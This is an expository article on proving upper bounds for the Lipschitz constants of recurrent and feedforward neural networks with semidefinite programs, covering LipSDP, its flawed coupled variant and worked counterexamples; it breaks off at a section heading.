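# Lipschitz bounds for recurrent neural networks by convex relaxation, and what known input constraints add to them

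## What a Lipschitz constant says about a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal memory from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks to predict how physical systems evolve, such as the water levels in a chain of tanks, and controllers act on the predictions. The inputs come from sensors, which have errors. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs in its output, so it limits how much a sensor error can change a prediction.

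Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) note in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks without memory, so in practice it is feasible only for small networks. The alternative is to prove an upper bound on the constant. One way is to replace each nonlinear function in the network with a quadratic inequality and solve a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) built such a method, RNN-SDP, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*. They then added the known range of the inputs as a constraint, which improved the bounds by 1.1% on average. Whether the gain is this small only for their networks or more generally depends on what exactly the constant measures.

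### The network and its unrolled form

At time step $t$ the network combines an input vector $x_t$ with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which is its memory, and computes a new hidden state and an output:

$$h_t = \varphi(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b), \qquad y_t = W_{\text{out}} h_t + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Training sets the matrices $W_h$, $W_x$, $W_{\text{out}}$ and the vectors $b$, $b_{\text{out}}$. The activation function $\varphi$ acts on each component separately. It is classically the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, but ReLU, which maps $v$ to $\max(0, v)$, is also common. A neuron's pre-activation is the input to its activation function.

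Written out for three steps from an initial state $h_0$, the recurrence becomes

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= \varphi(W_h h_0 + W_x x_1 + b),\\ h_2 &= \varphi(W_h h_1 + W_x x_2 + b),\\ h_3 &= \varphi(W_h h_2 + W_x x_3 + b), \qquad y_3 = W_{\text{out}} h_3 + b_{\text{out}}. \end{aligned}$$

The result is a three-layer feedforward network that differs from a standard one only in that a new input enters at each layer and all the layers share their weights. This rewriting, called unrolling, works for any fixed number of steps $N$ (the horizon). It makes $y_N$ a function of one long vector $v = (x_1, \dots, x_N, h_0)$, so methods for feedforward networks apply.

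### The constant, and numbers on either side of it

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(v) - f(v')\| \le L\,\|v - v'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs considered. The norm here is the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squares. For a linear map $v \mapsto Wv$ the constant equals the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest singular value of $W$, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has spectral norm 3 even though it shrinks one of its two directions.

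Both tanh and ReLU have Lipschitz constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The composition's constant can be much smaller than this product, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. The product over all layers takes little computation, but for this reason it is usually far too large, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

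A certified bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the true constant. An empirical lower bound comes from the other side: choose two inputs $v$ and $v'$, run the network on both and compute

$$\frac{\|y_N - y_N'\|}{\|v - v'\|}.$$

The true constant is at least as large as this ratio for any pair, and a search keeps the largest ratio it finds. The search may miss the worst pair, so its result cannot support a safety claim. Luo and colleagues make this point about CLEVER, which estimates a constant from sampled gradients and gives tighter numbers without a formal certificate. Empirical lower bounds are still useful for judging a certified bound. If the two numbers are close, the certified bound cannot be very loose. A large gap can mean that the bound is loose, that the search was poor, or both.

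Bounds also differ in whether they hold for all inputs (global) or only for inputs in a stated region (local). The local constant never exceeds the global one and may be much smaller. For example, tanh has slope 1 at zero but only about 0.07 at $v = 2$, so a neuron whose pre-activation stays above 2 passes on very little of any disturbance.

### One output or the whole sequence

For a recurrent network one also has to say which output counts. The pointwise constant runs from all the inputs and the initial state to the output at a single time step. The incremental gain, the usual measure in control theory, runs from the whole input sequence to the whole output sequence. In the form that *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives, a network has gain at most $\gamma$ if any two runs from the same initial state satisfy

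$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \|y_t - y_t'\|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T} \|x_t - x_t'\|^2 \quad \text{for every } T.$$

Hamelbeck and Schiffer chose the pointwise constant because the sequence version can understate sensitivity. In their example, input disturbances of size 4 and 3 at two successive steps produce output changes of size 5 and 0. The ratio is 5/4 = 1.25 for the first step alone but 5/5 = 1 for the whole sequence, because the second disturbance enlarges the denominator even though it came too late to affect the first output.

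The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns one pair of sequences, and a Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all pairs. If the second disturbance is zero, the sequence ratio is again at least 1.25. When both definitions treat the initial state the same way, the sequence constant over $N$ steps is at least the largest pointwise constant over those steps, and at most $\sqrt{N}$ times it. A better reason to use the pointwise constant is that it directly bounds the error in one particular prediction, which is often what a controller needs. The incremental gain also bounds that error, but the bound may be very loose.

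### From a bound to a certificate

If $L$ is a certified bound for a predictor and the disturbance $\delta$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$, the output moves by at most $L\varepsilon$. With $L = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the prediction shifts by at most 0.03. The norm covers the entire stacked input, so an error of 0.01 in a single sensor at each of 100 steps has norm $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The bound does not measure how accurate the undisturbed prediction was. *BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026), a study of learned models for robot control, bounds the total error by the sum of the model's own error and the error that the disturbance adds.

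A classifier returns one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Let the margin $m$ be the highest score minus the second highest. The prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt 2$ appears because two scores can move at once. If the score vector moves by a distance $\ell$, the leading score can fall by $\ell/\sqrt 2$ while another rises by the same amount, which closes the gap between them by $\sqrt 2\,\ell$. With a margin of 1.2 and $L = 2$, the certified radius is about 0.42. Dividing the margin by $L$ alone would give 0.6, but some disturbances of that size might flip the prediction. Luo and colleagues prove the result for general $p$-norms, with a factor of $2^{1-1/p}$.

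*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) constructs a function that attains this radius, so no larger radius can be certified from $L$ alone. It helps to bound the sensitivity of each score difference separately, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes, because the $\sqrt 2$ is then no longer needed. Every version certifies only that the prediction does not change, and Brau and colleagues stress that a network that is confidently wrong at some input stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

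Any number above the true constant can replace $L$ in these formulas, though the guarantee becomes weaker. An empirical lower bound cannot be used this way because it may be smaller than the true constant.

### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of some unknowns under the condition that a symmetric matrix, linear in those unknowns (constant entries are allowed), has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Take one unknown $\rho$ and the matrix

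$$M(\rho) = \begin{pmatrix} -\rho & 3 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and look for the smallest $\rho$ at which $M(\rho)$ has no positive eigenvalue. The condition means that $-\rho a^2 + 6ac - c^2$ is never positive, whatever the numbers $a$ and $c$. Completing the square turns this expression into $-(c - 3a)^2 + (9 - \rho)a^2$, so the answer is $\rho = 9$. (At $\rho = 5$ the eigenvalues are about 0.61 and −6.61, and the condition fails; at $\rho = 9$ they are 0 and −10.) Now read $a$ as an input change and $c = 3a$ as the output change of the function $y = 3x$. The expression then equals $c^2 - \rho a^2$, and the condition proves that the squared output change is at most $\rho$ times the squared input change. The certified bound is $\sqrt 9 = 3$, which is the exact slope. For a recurrent network the matrix can have hundreds or thousands of rows and a numerical solver does the work, but the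 logic is the same. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum, and any $\rho$ that meets the condition gives a valid bound even if a smaller one exists.

### Why the initial state counts as an input

An error in the initial state $h_0$ hardly matters if the network runs long enough for the effect of $h_0$ to fade, but it can matter in model predictive control. There, the controller uses a model to predict some steps ahead, optimises a plan over that horizon, applies only the first control input and then plans again from new measurements. In the robot controller of Schulze and colleagues, a recurrent network re-estimates a summary of the current conditions, such as an unknown payload, before each new plan. When the prediction model is itself recurrent and the controller restarts it for each plan, every run begins from a new estimate of $h_0$ and may end before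 an error in that estimate has faded.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore put $h_0$ into the input vector, where an error in it counts like any other disturbance. They criticise earlier work on incremental gain by Revay and colleagues for not accounting for initialisation, which is too strong. The certificate in that work has the form

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|y_t - y_t'\|^2 \le \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{T}\|x_t - x_t'\|^2 + d(h_0, h_0'),$$

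with a term $d$ that vanishes when the two initial states agree. The effect of initialisation is there, but outside $\gamma$, so someone who knows only $\gamma$ has no figure for it.

Stacking also has the drawback that rescaling the inputs changes $L$, because one unit of error in the hidden state counts as much as one unit in an input. Schulze and colleagues divide each measurement channel by its standard deviation before applying their gain bound, because the channels have different physical units.

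### Fixed and unlimited horizons

For any fixed $N$ the Lipschitz constant is finite, however badly the network behaves. With an activation of constant 1, a single step gives

$$\|\Delta h_t\| \le \|W_h\|\,\|\Delta h_{t-1}\| + \|W_x\|\,\|\Delta x_t\|,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the difference between two runs. Three steps give

$$\|\Delta h_3\| \le \|W_h\|^3\|\Delta h_0\| + \|W_h\|^2\|W_x\|\,\|\Delta x_1\| + \|W_h\|\,\|W_x\|\,\|\Delta x_2\| + \|W_x\|\,\|\Delta x_3\|.$$

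All the coefficients are finite, even after a thousand steps. The constant is finite at any fixed horizon, even without the stable training that Hamelbeck and Schiffer say guarantees this and so makes their method applicable. Stability matters for a bound that holds for all horizons at once.

If $\|W_h\| < 1$, the coefficients shrink geometrically with the age of the disturbance, and their sum stays below a fixed limit. Without some form of damping, the Lipschitz constant can grow without bound as the sequence gets longer. For example, suppose $h_t = \tanh(1.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and all inputs are zero. Near $h = 0$ the slope of tanh is almost 1, so a sufficiently small error in $h_0$ grows by nearly 10% per step, or by a factor of about 117 over 50 steps. The flat ends of tanh limit the absolute size of the error but not its ratio to the initial error, which can be arbitrarily small. The condition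 $\|W_h\| < 1$ is sufficient for a bounded constant but not necessary. If a network has two neurons, and the first receives the second's previous state with weight 10 while the second receives no previous state, then the spectral norm of $W_h$ is 10, yet $h_0$ has no influence after two steps.

Control theorists call a network contracting if, for some constants $K$ and $\lambda < 1$, the difference between two runs on the same inputs is at most $K\lambda^t$ times the initial difference after $t$ steps. If every update multiplies state differences by at most $\lambda$, the effect of old inputs also fades. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) gives a formula for how fast. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, inputs of norm at most 1 and an update that is 1-Lipschitz in the input, dropping all inputs older than eight steps changes the state by less than 0.01.

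A recurrent network can forget its initial state quickly and still be sensitive to its input, a distinction that *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) draws explicitly. For example, the network $h_t = \tanh(0.1\,h_{t-1} + 100\,x_t)$ loses its initial state almost at once but can magnify a small input error a hundredfold. A bound on a network's gain over unlimited time therefore has to account for the size of the response as well as its decay.

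### A running example

A network with a single neuron is small enough to check by hand:

$$h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t + b), \qquad y_t = h_t.$$

Here $W_h = 0.8$, $W_x = 0.5$ and $W_{\text{out}} = 1$. The recurrent weight is below 1, so the network is contracting and its pointwise constant stays bounded as the horizon grows. Unrolled for three steps, the network is a function of the four numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and $h_0$. The bias $b$ is deliberately left unspecified. It has no effect on a global bound that uses only the overall slope limits of tanh, but once the inputs have a known range, it helps determine whether the neuron operates on the steep middle of tanh or on one of its flat ends.

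## 2018 to 2020: from products of weight norms to a semidefinite program

In 2018 the standard upper bound on a feedforward network's Lipschitz constant was the product of its layers' spectral norms. A year later a semidefinite program called LipSDP gave much tighter bounds, and the later methods for recurrent networks build on it. The most general version of LipSDP relied on a false lemma, so a restricted version is used today.

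### The product of spectral norms

A feedforward network with $\ell$ hidden layers computes

$$h^0 = x, \qquad h^{k+1} = \varphi(W^k h^k + b^k), \qquad f(x) = W^\ell h^\ell + b^\ell,$$

where the superscripts number the layers. Because tanh and ReLU have Lipschitz constant 1, the composition rule gives

$$L \le \|W^\ell\|\,\|W^{\ell-1}\|\cdots\|W^0\|.$$

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this bound to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They also estimate how much misalignment between layers inflates it. An activation multiplies each coordinate of a small disturbance by a slope between 0 and 1, so it can only partly correct the misalignment. Suppose one matrix's strongest output direction and the direction the next matrix stretches most are independent random unit vectors with many coordinates. An activation maximizes their inner product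 by keeping the coordinates in which the two vectors agree in sign and setting the rest to zero. The result is about $1/\pi \approx 0.32$, compared with 1 for perfect alignment.

If each matrix also stretches one direction far more than all others, the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the total factor is $\pi^4 \approx 97$. Trained weights are not random, and their second singular values are rarely negligible, so Scaman and Virmaux treat this as an ideal case.

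They measured the gap directly on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on synthetic data. The data had only two inputs, so a grid search could find the true constant almost exactly. They also tested their own improvement, SeqLip, which cuts the network between consecutive weight matrices and maximises over the slopes of each activation layer separately.

| Layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Grid search |
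|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The norm product is five times too large at four layers and more than 1,100 times too large at ten. SeqLip is tighter, but at ten layers it is still about 144 times too large. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the norm product was $3.62 \times 10^7$ and SeqLip gave $5.45 \times 10^6$. For layers of that size, Scaman and Virmaux kept only the 200 largest singular values and searched for the maximum greedily, so the SeqLip figure for AlexNet is not a certified bound.

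### Exact computation is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly unless P = NP, even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, $f(x) = M_2\,\varphi(M_1 x)$.

As long as no neuron switches on or off, such a network is linear. Each hidden neuron $i$ has a slope $\sigma_i$ of 0 or 1, and the network multiplies input changes by the matrix $M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,M_1$. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over the on-off patterns that occur. There can be about a million patterns with 20 hidden neurons, and more than $10^{30}$ with 100.

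A long list does not prove hardness, since a clever algorithm might avoid going through it. The proof therefore starts from a problem that is already known to be NP-hard: given vectors $g_1, \dots, g_n$, maximise

$$\sum_i (g_i^\top \sigma)^2 \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le \sigma_k \le 1.$$

The vectors $g_i$ form the columns of $M_1$, and $M_2$ sums the hidden neurons. Then $M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,M_1$ is the row vector $(g_1^\top\sigma, \dots, g_n^\top\sigma)$, whose squared norm is the sum to maximise. The $g_i$ are linearly independent, so every on-off pattern occurs for some input. The sum is convex in $\sigma$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where every $\sigma_k$ is 0 or 1. A fast algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore solve the original problem too.

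The problem is also hard for recurrent networks, because if $W_h = 0$, the output at any one step is a network of exactly this form. But the theorem does not rule out good approximations. Wang and Prakriya (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, derive both hardness and approximability results from one geometric framework, and the resulting algorithms are semidefinite programs.

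### From a slope limit to a quadratic inequality

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the activation function with an inequality that the function's inputs and outputs always satisfy.

Run the network on two different inputs. Let $\Delta v$ be the resulting difference in one neuron's pre-activation and $\Delta h$ the difference in its output. An activation is slope-restricted to $[\alpha, \beta]$ if the ratio $s = \Delta h/\Delta v$ lies in that interval for every pair of distinct points. This is the same as $(s - \alpha)(s - \beta) \le 0$. Multiplying by $\Delta v^2$ and changing the sign removes the fraction:

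$$(\Delta h - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\beta\,\Delta v - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

For tanh and ReLU, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the slope inequality becomes

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta v - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

The inequality means that the output moves in the same direction as the pre-activation, and no further. When the pre-activation of a tanh neuron goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.762, and $0.762 \times 0.238 \approx 0.18$ is non-negative. A rise of 1.2 would give $-0.24$, and a fall of 0.1 would give $-0.11$, so the inequality excludes both.

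For a single neuron, the quadratic form is equivalent to the slope limit. But the slope limit does not account for where on the curve the neuron operates. The inequality contains only differences, so neither the pre-activations themselves nor the biases appear in it.

The bound remains valid if the interval is wider than necessary. For example, Fazlyab and colleagues list $[0, 1]$ for the sigmoid function, but its steepest slope is 1/4. Luo and colleagues point this out in correcting Scaman and Virmaux, who also gave 1. In a sigmoid network, using $[0, 1/4]$ lowers the LipSDP bound by a factor of four for each hidden layer.

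### The program for one hidden layer

Take $f(x) = W^1\varphi(W^0 x + b^0) + b^1$. Between two runs the biases cancel, so $\Delta v = W^0\Delta x$ and $\Delta f = W^1\Delta h$. The aim is to find the smallest $\rho$ for which

$$\|W^1\Delta h\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

If $\Delta h$ could be any vector at all, no $\rho$ would work. The slope inequalities limit $\Delta h$, and the proof brings them in through a weighted sum. Give each hidden neuron $i$ a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and require that

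$$\|W^1\Delta h\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta h_i) \le 0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, with $\Delta v = W^0\Delta x$. (The factor 2 only avoids fractions later.) When the differences come from two actual runs of the network, every term of the sum is non-negative. The first two terms together can then be at most zero, which is the bound we want. For combinations of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$ that violate a slope limit, the sum can be negative, and this is what makes the requirement possible to meet. Control theorists call this way of adding constraints into a proof the S-procedure.

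The left-hand side is quadratic in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, so the requirement is that the matrix

$$M(\rho, T) = \begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & (W^0)^\top T \\ T W^0 & (W^1)^\top W^1 - 2T \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n),$$

has no positive eigenvalue. For a general slope interval, the off-diagonal blocks gain a factor $\alpha + \beta$ and the top-left block an extra term $-2\alpha\beta\,(W^0)^\top T W^0$. The matrix is linear in $\rho$ and the $\lambda_i$. Minimising $\rho$ is therefore a semidefinite program, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a certified bound.

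One step of the running example, $y_1 = \tanh(0.8\,h_0 + 0.5\,x_1 + b)$, has a single neuron with weight vector $w = (0.8,\ 0.5)$. Write $u$ for the change in the stacked input $(h_0, x_1)$ and $c$ for the change in the output. With $\lambda = 1$ the left-hand side is

$$c^2 - \rho\|u\|^2 + 2c\,(w^\top u - c) = -(c - w^\top u)^2 + (w^\top u)^2 - \rho\|u\|^2.$$

This is never positive when $\rho \ge \|w\|^2 = 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89$, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.89} \approx 0.943$. The norm product gives the same bound. With one neuron, the semidefinite program can't improve on it, because tanh has slope 1 at zero and the true Lipschitz constant is therefore also $\sqrt{0.89}$.

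In a deeper network, the sum has one term for every neuron in every layer, with $\Delta v^k = W^k\Delta h^k$ for the neurons that layer $k$ feeds. The matrix then has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, and the program covers all the layers together.

### Variants and experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions that differ in the number of multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron is the version derived above, with one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for all the neurons in a layer, which is faster and less accurate. LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate of the three, adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons.

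Even with a single multiplier per layer, the bound is no larger than the product of the weight norms. With one hidden layer and $\lambda = \|W^1\|^2$, the requirement holds for $\rho = \|W^0\|^2\|W^1\|^2$, so the optimal $\rho$ is at most this value.

The experiments ran on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory. For networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. The time grew about 140-fold for a sixfold increase in neurons, which is close to cubic growth. LipSDP-Layer took 2.9 and 473 seconds for the same two sizes.

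The largest network tested had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, or 50,000 neurons, and took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer. Fazlyab and colleagues split it into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results, so the solver never handled the whole network at once. Splitting keeps each program small, but each cut brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

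For accuracy, they trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to more than 97% test accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and than a method by Combettes and Pesquet whose running time grows exponentially with depth. The paper goes further and says that the true Lipschitz constants of these networks are very close to

$$\|W^\ell W^{\ell-1}\cdots W^0\|,$$

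which it calls the naive lower bound. This is the factor by which the network would magnify a disturbance if every activation had slope 1 at the same time. The slope limits allow that case, so no LipSDP bound can be smaller than this number. The true constant can be, because the network may never reach such a state. For example, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ is zero for every $x$, yet the product of its weights has norm 1. When a LipSDP bound comes close to the naive lower bound, slope limits alone have little more to offer for that network. Whether the bound is also close to the true constant needs a separate check, such as an empirical lower bound.

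Fazlyab and colleagues also used LipSDP to compare training methods and activation functions. Classifiers trained to withstand perturbations, by either of two methods, had lower bounds than classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Networks with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, had higher bounds than otherwise identical ReLU networks. Because these are upper bounds, the comparisons suggest that the networks differ in sensitivity but don't prove it.

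### Two neurons that cancel

A very small network shows what LipSDP gains over the norm product and where it stops. Let

$$y = \tanh(x) - \tanh(x),$$

computed by two hidden neurons with $W^0 = (1,\ 1)^\top$ and $W^1 = (1,\ -1)$. The output is always zero, so the true constant is 0. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt 2$, so the norm product is 2.

For the semidefinite program, let $a$ be the input change, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the output changes of the two neurons, and give both the same multiplier $\lambda$. The left-hand side of the requirement is

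$$(c_1 - c_2)^2 - \rho a^2 + 2\lambda\big[c_1(a - c_1) + c_2(a - c_2)\big].$$

With $p = c_1 + c_2$ and $d = c_1 - c_2$, it becomes

$$(1 - \lambda)\,d^2 - \lambda\,(p - a)^2 + (\lambda - \rho)\,a^2.$$

This is never positive if and only if $\lambda \ge 1$ and $\rho \ge \lambda$. The smallest possible $\rho$ is 1, so the certified bound is 1.

Unequal multipliers cannot improve on this. Suppose the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, so that $c_1 = a$ and $c_2 = 0$. Then $c_1(a - c_1)$ and $c_2(a - c_2)$ are both zero, so the multipliers have no effect. The condition reduces to $a^2 - \rho a^2 \le 0$, which requires $\rho \ge 1$.

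This case never arises in the real network. Both neurons receive the same pre-activation, so their slopes are always equal and their contributions cancel. The program lets each slope vary independently between 0 and 1, so their difference can be as large as 1. The norm product relies only on the fact that an activation does not magnify differences. That would also be true of slopes between $-1$ and 1, whose difference can reach 2. In this example, the entire improvement from 2 to 1 comes from the fact that tanh never decreases.

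Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) show in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* that the same improvement is possible without a solver. We can write $\tanh(v) = v/2 + \psi(v)$, where $\psi$ has slopes between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. The two linear parts cancel, and the norm product for the remainder is $\tfrac12 \times \sqrt2 \times \sqrt2 = 1$. The paper proves that a bound of this kind never exceeds the product of the weight norms.

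A certified bound of 1 for a function that is constantly zero looks poor, but the program has no way to do better with the information it receives. Consider

$$y = \tanh(x + b) - \tanh(x - b).$$

The weights are unchanged, so the matrix $M(\rho, T)$ is too. At $x = -b$ the first neuron has slope 1, while the second has input $-2b$, where its slope is about 0.07 for $b = 1$ and tends to zero as $b$ grows. The slope of the whole function there is 0.93 for $b = 1$ and approaches 1 for large $b$. A bound that depends only on the weights and the slope limits has to hold for all these networks, so it cannot be below 1. A method can certify a smaller bound only if it takes the biases into account.

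### The coupling error

LipSDP-Network tried to exploit the fact that all neurons use the same activation function. Within a single run, any two neurons $i$ and $j$ correspond to two points on the same curve, and the slope between these points lies in $[0, 1]$. Therefore

$$(h_i - h_j)\big[(v_i - v_j) - (h_i - h_j)\big] \ge 0.$$

This is correct. A Lipschitz proof, however, compares two runs and needs a statement about differences between them. Fazlyab and colleagues claimed that the same inequality holds for those:

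$$(\Delta h_i - \Delta h_j)\big[(\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j) - (\Delta h_i - \Delta h_j)\big] \ge 0.$$

Two ReLU neurons are enough to refute it. Let the pre-activation of the first move from 0 to 1, and that of the second from $-2$ to $-1$. Both pre-activations change by 1. The first output rises by 1, and the second stays at zero. The left-hand side is

$$(1 - 0)\big[(1 - 1) - (1 - 0)\big] = -1,$$

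where the claim requires a non-negative number. (With LipSDP's factor of 2 the value is $-2$.) Each neuron still satisfies its own slope inequality, with both products equal to zero. Only the coupled inequality fails.

The error in the proof is in the step from one run to two. The proof fixes the first run and describes each neuron by the function $\delta \mapsto \varphi(v_i + \delta) - \varphi(v_i)$, the change in output when the pre-activation moves by $\delta$. It then applies a lemma that holds when all the neurons share one function. These functions generally differ, because the neurons have different starting pre-activations $v_i$. In the ReLU example, the first neuron's function rises immediately, while the second's is flat until $\delta = 2$.

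Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) discovered the error and published counterexamples in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Their main one is a tanh network with

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^0 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^1 = -0.5.$$

Since tanh is an odd function, this network computes $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5$, which is the example above with $b = 1$ and a constant subtracted. It approximates the cosine on $[-\pi/2, \pi/2]$ to within 0.0843, so Pauli and colleagues put its Lipschitz constant at about 1. Differentiating the formula gives a maximum slope of about 0.93.

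Now apply LipSDP-Network with a multiplier of 1 on the coupled inequality and 0 on everything else. The two neurons have identical input weights, so $\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2 = 0$ and the requirement reads

$$(c_1 - c_2)^2 - \rho a^2 - 2(c_1 - c_2)^2 = -(c_1 - c_2)^2 - \rho a^2 \le 0.$$

It holds for every positive $\rho$, so the method wrongly certifies a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to zero for a function whose slope reaches 0.93. The same calculation would give the right answer for $\tanh(x) - \tanh(x)$, because those two neurons always have equal pre-activations, which makes the coupled inequality valid. The two networks differ in their biases, which the matrix does not contain.

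Pauli and colleagues also give a ReLU counterexample to the lemma itself, in which one neuron moves from $-1.5$ to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. They report $-2$ for the quadratic form. A hand calculation gives $-3$, but either value disproves the lemma.

Allowing only diagonal matrices $T$ repairs the program by removing the coupled terms, and it leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer unchanged. For the cosine-like network, the repaired program gives a bound of 1, about 7% above the true constant.

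The error also undermines a check reported in 2019. Fazlyab and colleagues found that the bounds from LipSDP-Network almost coincided with the naive lower bound, and took this as a sign of accuracy. This agreement was no evidence that the bounds were valid, because in the counterexample the coupled program's invalid bound also falls to the naive lower bound, $\|W^1W^0\| = 0$.

The coupled version remained in use for some time. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, which shares three authors with the original, developed a faster solver that still allowed coupling between nearby neurons. A footnote added after publication accepts the counterexample and states that in general only the diagonal case certifies the Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab, the first author of the 2019 paper, states the theorem with a diagonal $T$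 in his 2023 work with Entesari. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, also use a diagonal $T$ and state that this avoids the counterexamples. The inequality for a single run is still true, and *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) includes coupled terms in that form.

Diagonal LipSDP was accurate enough to be useful in training. Pauli and colleagues alternated ordinary training steps with a semidefinite program that kept the certified bound small. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons, their method reduced the bound from 96.6 to 8.74, while test accuracy fell only from 96.65% to 96.45%. Penalising large weights in the usual way gave a similar bound of 9.49, but accuracy dropped to 90.58%. Their method increased training time from 56 seconds to 2,566. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz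 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes diagonal LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, and as much harder to scale than the norm product.

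## 2020 to 2024: bounding a recurrent network's gain over unlimited time

LipSDP handles a network with a fixed number of layers. An unrolled recurrent network gains a layer with every time step, so a bound for 50 steps does not cover 51. Control theorists avoid unrolling by proving an inequality about a single step that holds for every state and input, then summing it over time. This gives one bound on the incremental gain from the whole input sequence to the whole output sequence, and it holds for any number of steps.

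### A linear system in feedback with its activations

The activations are the only nonlinear part of a recurrent network. Without them, what remains is a linear system that takes in the previous state, the new input and the activations' outputs, and produces the next state, the output and the pre-activations. The pre-activations go into the activations, whose results come back into the linear system, so the two form a loop:

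$$\begin{aligned} h_t &= A h_{t-1} + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t,\\ v_t &= C_1 h_{t-1} + D_{11} w_t + D_{12} x_t + b, \qquad w_t = \varphi(v_t),\\ y_t &= C_2 h_{t-1} + D_{21} w_t + D_{22} x_t. \end{aligned}$$

The standard network is the case $B_1 = I$, $C_1 = W_h$, $D_{12} = W_x$, $D_{21} = W_{\text{out}}$, with all other matrices zero, so the state is the vector of activation outputs. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses the general form with $D_{11} = 0$. In this form, part of the state can bypass the activations, so the class includes every stable linear system. According to *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, earlier families of provably contracting networks did not.

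Subtracting one run from another cancels the biases, and the differences satisfy the same linear equations. The only constraint on the activations is the slope inequality that LipSDP uses, $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$ for each neuron $i$.

### From one step to every horizon

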